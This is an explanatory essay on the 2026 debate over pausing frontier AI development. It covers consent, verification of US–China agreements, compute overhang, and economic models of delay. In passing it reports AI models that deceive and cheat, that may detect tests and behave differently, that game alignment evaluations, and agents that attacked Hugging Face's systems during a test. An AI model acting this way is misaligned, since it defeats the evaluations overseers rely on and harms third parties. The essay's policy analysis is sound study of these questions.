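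But companies do sometimes hold back without a law. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. In the example, companies choose only once, but real companies choose repeatedly, can watch one another, and can reward restraint by matching it.

Amodei relies on a similar effect, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. He concedes that the effect works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The effect has probably helped spread practices such as embedded evaluators, which reduce a company's lead only slightly. A long halt reduces it far more, and nothing so far suggests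 that companies would copy one voluntarily.

### Who should have to prove what?

For most products, society can let people try things and make them pay for any damage afterwards, but that doesn't work when the damage is permanent. No lawsuit can undo the release of an engineered pathogen, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen and copied. Human extinction is the extreme case. Since the developer profits from the model and knows the most about it, supporters of a pause conclude that the developer should have to prove it safe before going further, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous.

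In the United States, a company must already show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and needs the regulator's clearance even to begin testing it in people. An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets airworthiness standards, and regulators can later ground a model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Amodei uses the aviation comparison when he argues that governments should be able to block the release of an AI system.

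The comparison supports shifting the burden of proof, but it fails in several places. Drug trials and flight tests work because regulators know what to measure. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A regulator who demanded proof today would face Westover's objection that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model.

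A new aircraft normally can't harm the public until someone flies it, whereas all the 2026 incidents described above happened before release or during tests. This difference also strengthens the case for a pause, because a hold on release would have prevented none of them. A rule based on aviation would have to apply much earlier in development. The clearance a drug needs before its first human trials is a closer precedent.

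The history of both industries is less helpful to supporters of a pause. American aircraft flew for more than 20 years before federal certification began in 1926, and Congress required proof of safety for new drugs only in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people. The government did not stop either industry while it prepared the rules. It could learn from disasters because each did limited damage. The argument for treating AI differently therefore depends heavily on the claim that humanity might not recover from a single AI disaster.

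Some people think even a modest chance of such a disaster is reason enough to pause. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee in a 2026 Michigan congressional race, said that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon release, an authoritarian takeover or an economy-wrecking AI hacker was too much, according to Common Dreams. But the case for a pause also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A pause that cut the chance from 5% to 1% would be worth much more than one that cut it to 4.9%, yet Lawrence's argument applies equally to both.

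Amodei says the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right, somebody still has to check that the companies have made the right choices, and METR's reviews suggest nobody can yet do so with much confidence.

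### Nobody asked the public

The fourth argument is about consent. AI companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk that the public has not accepted, either directly or through its representatives. Imposing such a risk on people without their agreement is wrong, so the companies should stop until the public has decided. This argument doesn't require a high probability of disaster, and it would apply even to a company that was managing the risk well.

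The case for pausing drew much of its force from warnings by laboratory staff in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic that month. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private (The Washington Times, 2026). Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views of his post within two days. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said no single breakthrough had driven him out. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control".

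Several colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but said the risk from present models was low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, also formerly of DeepMind, was more worried about how much power the laboratories were accumulating. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace, and that no company or country could solve the problem alone.

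These statements are poor evidence about the size of the risk. They report beliefs, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, since nobody can reliably measure the risk. Alarmed employees also have more reason to speak out than relaxed ones. But the statements support the consent argument much better. A person who thinks their work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone owes other people a say in it, even if the estimate is wrong.

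Forlini complained that Coxon never explained what to do about the danger. According to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026), Coxon did hope that the Hugging Face incident might make the laboratories more willing to work together on pacing. But he had also accused both companies of racing, and his hope doesn't explain how to make them cooperate.

It is harder to say what would count as consent. If every individual had a veto, nobody could build a power station. Democracies usually make decisions about shared risks through legislatures, so Congress could consent by passing a law that allows development to continue under certain conditions. But Congress can't consent for the billions of people who live in other countries. Patients waiting for treatments haven't agreed to a delay, either. Amodei accepts the underlying principle, writing that society "must have a say" and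 that slower development would leave more time for public debate.

The consent argument therefore supports a different pause than the other arguments do. This pause would last only until the public had made a real decision. If the public accepted the risk, the pause would end even if the safety work was unfinished.

### What would anyone do with the extra time?

The main objection to the case for pausing is that stopping capabilities work doesn't by itself make any model safer. If nobody learns anything during the pause, it only postpones the danger.

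Amodei sees little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Researchers who wanted to study those behaviours had almost nothing to examine. Current models show all of them, and he now calls the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He writes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

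He is probably right about technical research in 2023, but the open letter of that year also asked for regulators, auditors and liability rules. Governments didn't need a stronger model to start building these. If they had begun in earnest then, there might be less need to pause for those institutions now.

There is also more to do in 2026. Researchers can study what caused the summer's incidents and whether new training methods prevent similar ones. Evaluators can work on tests that models can't learn to game. Cotra's complaint suggests this work should come before any formal auditing of safety claims. Companies can protect their model weights better, which was one of the two purposes of Anthropic's six-week delay.

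A pause does not automatically lead to safety work. A law can stop a training run, but the company may then assign its researchers to products, or to designing the model it will train when the pause ends. A fixed end date rewards that behaviour, while ending the pause when a developer passes a safety test gives the developer a reason to do the safety work.

Amodei's reasoning also makes a pause hard to time. If stronger models teach researchers more, there will always be a reason to build one more before stopping. Pausing too early would leave researchers little to study, but if the pause comes too late, dangerous models will already be running. Supporters think the incidents and METR's findings show the right time is now. Nobody can prove that in advance, but waiting too long could be much worse than stopping too soon.

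### When no affordable pause is long enough

Some people accept every part of this case and still think a temporary pause is too weak. The time needed for safety depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reproduces a graph by Hubinger's colleague Chris Olah, on which the possible difficulty ranges from trivial, through comparable to inventing the steam engine or the Apollo programme, to perhaps impossible. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can solve it by trial and error. The Apollo programme needed about eight years of intense work to land people on the Moon, so a problem of that size would outlast a pause of a year or two, and anything harder could take decades.

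Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach looks workable if careful engineering and good intentions are mostly enough. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". Lifland expects the problems to be harder than Amodei does, and doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. His group's main goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to build it safely.

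The case for a ban starts from that pessimism. If making AI safe may take decades, a company or country would have to hold back for that long while the temptation to resume grows and computing power gets cheaper. Any politically feasible pause would then end with the problem unsolved. It would be safer to prohibit superintelligence outright and require anyone who wants to build it to persuade the world to lift the ban.

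Lifland does not go that far, since he would resume development slowly if talks with China failed. A permanent ban also requires more confidence than the evidence supports. Hubinger calls alignment hard and unsolved, which doesn't mean it is unsolvable, and he considers most current models "pretty well aligned". If researchers found a reliable method, a permanent ban would withhold the benefits for no reason. A ban that lasts until scientists agree avoids that problem and could still last decades.

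The incentives to race in the payoff table would also persist under either kind of prohibition. In that example, a company that raced alone gained a larger share of a market. The only builder of superintelligence might expect to gain far more, and perhaps no fine would be large enough to deter it. In that case, enforcement would depend on finding and stopping the project before it succeeded.

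## What is the case against a pause?

The US government's main objection to a pause is that American law can't stop a project in China, so the United States could lose its lead. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his pacing plan, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said the government could add guardrails but named none. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national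 security.

Business leaders and researchers have other objections, and several of those would stand even if China agreed to stop.

### Would rivals keep going?

If American companies paused AI development for several years and Chinese companies did not, the most capable models in the world would be Chinese. Those models would be just as dangerous, and the United States would have less influence over them. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a voluntary industry pause can't change the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They expect deterrence to do more, with states threatening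 to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

How much this matters depends on how long the United States could stop before China overtook it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months. Yet in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures can all be right, because a model can score within 3% of the leader on a test even if it reached that level many months later, especially if both are near the top of the scale.

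A six-month lead lasts longer than six months if the leader stops. Gan (2026) explains why with a simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A rival advances through its own research and by copying the leader, but it slows as it catches up because there is less left to copy. If *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the distance the rival covers each month by its own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, the rival catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

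Suppose a rival is six steps behind and initially moves one step a month, four-fifths of it by copying. Then *a* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13, so the rival needs about 12 months to catch up. If it copied nothing, it would need only six. Gan chose the model's settings to match the AI Futures Project's guess of a 12-month catch-up, so the model can't confirm that guess, but it does show that the guess requires the rival to depend heavily on copying. Nobody has measured that dependence directly. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency.

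People who want to slow down without losing the lead usually point to export controls on chips. Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and that the controls help defend it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Computing power also matters in Gan's model, where a rival with as much of it as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Chip controls therefore make a short American pause less risky, but a long one would still be risky, and the controls probably give Beijing less reason to cooperate.

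Most supporters of a pause want China to stop too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that even Pause AI, a campaign group with some of the strongest demands, mainly asks for an international pause enforced by treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that lost control of its own system would gain little from finishing first. As evidence on the other side, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

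During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the governments to "exchange views", not to limit AI training. Altman had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. The incident channel could still help a later agreement by giving each government a quick way to ask the other about suspected cheating.

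### What could inspectors check?

Even if China signed, the United States would need to know that Chinese companies had really stopped. Inspectors would probably start with chips. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as power plants produce, so they are hard to hide, and sales records show where most chips went. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The estimate comes from work on Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal that would hold back software progress while computing power grew under inspection. Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centers, and each could send auditors to the other's. Preparing the equipment to monitor those centers would take another one or two years.

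The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier developers need it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a limit on the size of training runs could be used for either a slowdown or a full stop. Inspectors could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and work inside the companies, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators already do. Inspectors who talk to researchers every day may hear about projects that can't be detected from electricity use.

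Even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. A discussion of the estimate puts the middle of that range at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Companies now pre-train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the hidden chips could probably support a training run as large as today's.

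Better methods are even harder to police, because a researcher who finds a way to train a model with half the computation can describe it in a few pages. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations would have fallen below various limits on computing power. It found that such limits alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and that US export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries. As methods improve, a training run below the legal threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

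Open-weight models pose a separate problem because anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a copy of the published weights. Inspectors might prevent the next release but couldn't collect the copies already made. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The treaty drafted in 2025 would restrict some research as well as limit chips, but its drafters admit that a secret government project could defeat it.

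However, inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case. In an example from Gan's model, which uses assumed payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does find out and resumes the race. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, a country that cheats gets 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is less than the 2.5 it would get by complying when *p* is above about 32%.

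At that level of detection, a country that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government might accept those odds if only market share were at stake, but probably not if it thought a rival's superintelligence could end its country's independence. Within a few years, governments could probably verify a limit on very large training runs well enough for an agreement about market share, but nobody has shown that they could verify it well enough when a country's independence is at risk.

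### Chips pile up while training stops

A pause that stops training but leaves chip factories running creates a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that companies could suddenly put to work when the pause ends. Capabilities might then jump instead of rising steadily. In a paper on the best timing for superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that better algorithms would accumulate too, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

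The effect can be large even after a one-year pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. Suppose a company pauses for a year before a stretch of development that would otherwise take 18 months. It then has four times as much computing power when it resumes and can finish in about 11 months. On these assumptions, the pause delays the end by only about five months, and the company moves through the most dangerous capability levels faster than it would have otherwise.

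This result requires the supply of chips to keep growing, which is likely if companies can still buy them to serve customers. Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers would prevent much of that growth, though a pause on training wouldn't. Computing power must also be what limits progress, because extra chips won't help as much if good data or new ideas are scarcer.

The overhang argument also assumes that companies will be free to use everything they have accumulated at once when the pause ends. A regulator could require a slower restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that after a year's delay, a company could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. An overhang can therefore free computing power for safety research, provided that someone can hold the company to the schedule.

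The longer a pause lasts, the faster AI could advance if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster. On that assumption, AI would improve itself 25 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 as it would have without the deal, and about 600 times as fast after a collapse in 2040. A year of progress would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought says this matters little to someone who already expects disaster at the normal pace. It matters far more to someone who thinks the risk is around 10% and expects a chip shortage to keep progress gradual, because the pause would create the sudden jump they thought unlikely.

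An international slowdown could well collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that it would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

Plan A would put American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. If either country broke the deal, the computing power built under it would be destroyed. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose, perhaps within days, between joining the race and losing its own data centers along with America's.

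The more obvious solution is to stop building chips too. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, though it isn't sure this is the better approach. It reasons that a government can add chips later more easily than it can persuade people to destroy them. One drawback is that better software is easier to steal than a data center. Larger models may also be safer than more efficient ones if researchers can read more of their reasoning.

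Growing computing power also gives governments less time to react to cheating. In Gan's example, the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 5.7 months after two years. Detecting cheating faster costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months. The dates depend on assumed payoffs, but a pause that lets chips accumulate generally becomes harder to police the longer it lasts.

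### Who would gain power?

Some critics see the companies' calls for a slowdown as a way to protect their position. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. Nadella made a milder version of the point, objecting to control by a handful of companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the heads of the laboratories that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". The companies could reply that any one of them would fall behind if it stopped alone, and that stopping together may break competition law.

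Whether a pause helps the leading companies depends on its design. If a law stops training above a fixed level, the leaders have to wait while smaller companies catch up. Licensing favors large companies because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more customers. The Sanders–Casar bill combines the two, with a pause followed by a system of charters. It might narrow the gap between leading and smaller companies for a year or two, then make it harder for new ones to enter.

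A pause might also give the government more power. Bostrom warns that enforcing one could require controls that push society in a totalitarian direction. If the law exempts national security, he expects AI work to move into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight, and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power.

In reply, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules to those for ordinary goods. Factories, large buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, much as food producers have done for decades. The comparison is fair for most of the rules, and it shows that nobody would need to search people's laptops. But Plan A would also eventually let both the United States and China halt the chips in a data center at any time, and food regulation gives no foreign government a comparable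 power.

Plan A argues that openness would limit the concentration of power. If companies had to publish their training methods, anyone with enough money for computing power could compete, and it would be harder to build a model with secret loyalties. But cheats could read the methods too. One Plan A author estimates that a covert project could use 38% of all progress under full openness, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. Forethought worries that the plan would bring China almost level with the United States in both chips and methods, and that a Chinese victory might leave one dictator in charge of the world.

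### Is the danger overstated?

Trump attributed the warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces" that were bringing up "things that won't happen". Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown because, he says, companies already face "significant liability" for harm, and each has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. Huang agrees that market forces are enough and says "we don't need any new laws". His company sells most of its chips to the firms that a pause would restrict, so he has a lot to lose from one.

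Liability makes companies careful about harms that courts can compensate, but much less careful about a disaster after which nobody could sue. The incidents of 2026 show that companies can miss dangerous behaviour even when they have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. METR's reviews do support doubts that the models of mid-2026 could cause a catastrophe, but they offer little reassurance about stronger models.

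Other critics think the debate is about the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, published a reply to the 2023 open letter. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and ignored harm that companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted rules that would make companies open about their systems and accountable for them. Halting the training of larger models would do almost nothing about these harms, because the systems that cause them are already in use.

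Many of the same institutions would help with both kinds of harm, including the auditors and liability rules that the 2023 letter asked for, so this objection doesn't show that a pause is a mistake. The critics' argument about attention is stronger, because Congress passes few technology laws and a long fight over superintelligence could use up the time it might have spent on hiring software or facial recognition.

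The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful methods take a long time to spread through the economy, and that people learn to manage the risks as they use them. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI. Their argument is strongest where harm depends on wide adoption, as in medicine or hiring. It is weaker for harms that require no adoption, such as an AI agent attacking other companies' computers during a test.

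Even some people who favour a slowdown share Amodei's view that researchers learn about safety from stronger models. Plan A gives the example of a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have spent years studying systems that nobody now uses. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and achieves nothing visible, people may refuse to support another when it would help.

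People could keep learning from AI during a pause on training, because companies could still deploy the models they have and researchers could still study how those models fail and how people misuse them. A pause on release would cut off more of that experience, which is a reason to be careful about which stage of development to stop and when.

### A pause without an end, or with too easy an end

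If a pause lasts "until guardrails exist", somebody has to decide that they do. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, even if nobody ever votes for one. He compares restarting AI to getting into cold water, because a government that means to restart can keep putting it off, as a swimmer does. This could happen even if the people in charge are consistent. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors will then have the same reason to wait.

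The condition for ending the pause could also be too easy to meet, if Congress passes a weak law or auditors give in to pressure. Bostrom calls the result "safety theater", and he worries that filling in forms would crowd out real work on risk. Guarding against both failures is difficult because a stricter condition makes weak rules less likely to end the pause, but also makes the pause more likely to never end.

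A renewable expiry date would partly address this, because lawmakers would have to act to keep the pause going. Arms control treaties have often worked this way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last 15 years. The Soviet Union collapsed long before then, and the United States and Russia negotiated another agreement. They later extended a successor treaty, New START, by five years only about a month before it would have expired, and Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended. A pause between rival powers therefore looks more likely to break down early than to become permanent. A domestic law without an expiry date, however, stays in force until legislators change it.

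Plan A acknowledges that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might waste the public's willingness to stop, use up the leading country's head start and leave the world with more chips. Yet Plan A puts the chance of a "great future" at 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown, compared with 20% with no slowdown and 95% with a well-run one. These are one person's guesses, but that person takes the objection seriously and still thinks a crude pause is better than none.

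### One company, one country or the whole world

The objections apply to some pauses more than others. The table compares a halt by one leading company, a halt one government imposes on its own companies, and a halt all the major AI powers agree to.

| Objection | One company | One country | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep going | Strong: rivals at home and abroad continue | Strong if the halt outlasts the country's lead | Weak, except for countries that refuse or cheat |
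| Nobody can check it | Weak: little depends on outsiders' trust | Moderate: inspectors have legal powers | Strong: governments must trust checks on their rivals |
| Compute overhang | Weak: the halt is usually short | Moderate, and grows with time | Strong if chip production continues |
| Incumbents or the state gain power | Weak: the company gives up ground | Strong, especially with a military exemption | Strong: enforcement needs international powers |
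| The danger is overstated | The company bears most of the cost | The country bears most of the cost | Everyone bears the cost |
| It never ends, or ends on weak rules | Weak: competition ends it | Strong: it depends on politics | Strong: no country is left to restart AI on its own |

Bostrom finds a halt by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can't last long, because the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government can impose a longer halt, which he thinks is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of mass hostility to AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Tighter enforcement of a global ban leaves fewer places where anyone could restart development, but if enforcement is loose, development continues in the countries least willing to cooperate.

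He also describes a more modest arrangement in case the United States and China are nearly level and about to build dangerous systems. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would confirm that their biggest AI data centers were idle. Rivals would stop together, nobody would have to police small experiments, and the fixed period would leave little time for an overhang to build up. People who think the danger is imaginary would still object, and both governments would need inspection methods they trust before the emergency arrives. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing these methods.

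## How much safety would a delay buy, and what would it cost?

Much of the disagreement about a pause is about amounts: how far a delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and how much people would give up in the meantime. A break-even rule puts these amounts side by side. A delay pays if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* + *R*

- Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, through better safety work or better rules.
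- *L* is what a catastrophe would destroy.
- *B* is the value lost because AI's benefits arrive later.
- *R* is the expected harm from any new risk the delay creates, such as a less careful rival taking the lead.

Comparing all of these requires a common unit, and lives are the easiest to follow. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and advanced AI would otherwise prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. Suppose also that a one-year pause lets a careless rival catch up, which raises the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point. The pause would then lead to 20 million deaths by delaying AI's benefits, and another 20 million expected deaths from the added risk. The table compares two invented cases that differ only in how much safety work gets done during the year.

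| | Year used well | Year mostly wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe (Δ*p*) | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved (Δ*p* × *L*) | 80 million | 16 million |
| Benefits postponed (*B*) | 20 million | 20 million |
| Risk added (*R*) | 20 million | 20 million |
| Does the delay pay? | Yes | No |

A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, let alone how much a year would change it, so the rule can't settle the argument, but it does show which disagreements matter. Someone who also counts future generations will put *L* far higher, which makes the postponed benefits trivial by comparison. But *R* rises with *L*, because *R* is also a risk of catastrophe. The wasted year would still fail, since it adds more risk than it removes.

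*B* matters to people alive now. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But people could still use today's models during a pause on frontier training, so *B* covers only what stronger models would add.

The rule also applies to each extra month of waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) imagines a society that faces a steady background risk of disaster while it waits to launch superintelligence and a one-off risk when it launches. The society should launch once another year of safety work would improve its odds by no more than the background risk would worsen them. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a launch risk of a few percent.

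### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long humanity should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises economic growth to a rate *g*, and each year of use carries a chance *δ* of extinction. Another year is worth it as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption to be about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. The size of the population cancels out, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

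Jones sets *g*, the growth rate with AI, at 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate. If the risk is 1% a year, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a risk equivalent to losing 6% of it, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and they should switch the AI off at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and no expert can reliably tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one.

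As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money. How quickly it rises depends on *γ*, a measure of how fast extra wealth loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At a 1% annual risk, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years.

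The answers differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, life today has a value of 6 under Jones's numbers and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so no amount of money would justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death. With *γ* at 1 there is no ceiling, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk short of certain death.

Jones finds, however, that a large risk of extinction can be bearable even when *γ* is high if AI also cures diseases. People would then gain years of life, the same thing they risk losing, and extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra money does.

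The model's main weakness, for anyone deciding on a temporary pause, is that it assumes a year of AI use carries the same risk whether developers have spent ten years on safety or none. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model so that a pause could reduce the risk and the economy could grow without AI in the meantime. Houlden later found an error in the code that chose the best length of pause. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

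### Letting the safer sectors go first

Jones treats AI as one technology that people either use or don't. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), lets each sector of the economy adopt it at a different time. In their model, the new technology is more productive than the old one but might turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. A sector that adopts the technology too early may be unable to switch back if a disaster comes.

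Under the best policy, sectors where the possible damage is below a set threshold adopt the technology now, and the others wait. As people become more confident that no disaster is coming, the threshold rises and more sectors join. For example, an office might get a drafting tool years before an electricity grid gets an automated controller. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

One surprising result is that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with its productivity. A more capable system can do more harm when something goes wrong, so it is worth learning more before relying on it. Under these assumptions, AI's rapid improvement is a reason for caution, although people often cite it as a reason not to wait. The mathematical *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adds that the threshold should also be lower when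 the old technology is improving quickly, since people then give up less by waiting.

Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. A separate tax for each sector could correct this completely. A single tax on all AI would help but usually wouldn't be enough, since the sectors where AI could harm the public most aren't always the ones where companies would harm themselves most. If a government can't set separate taxes, it can still do some good by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that two researchers tentatively recommend combining a tax on machine learning with limits in particular sectors.

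The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger as time passes. Gans (2024) points out that the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, waiting also delays evidence about whether waiting was necessary, and it may be better to adopt sooner and watch closely. That approach is possible for harms such as errors in medical advice, which a hospital can find and correct, but not for an irreversible disaster.

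Acemoglu and Lensman's result is also about how people use a technology, not how companies develop it. It supports keeping AI out of certain jobs for a while, but it offers little guidance on training runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working in any sector that a regulator could have closed to them.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, millions of lives would be lost with every month of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a model around that loss. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

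Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. If the only options were launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

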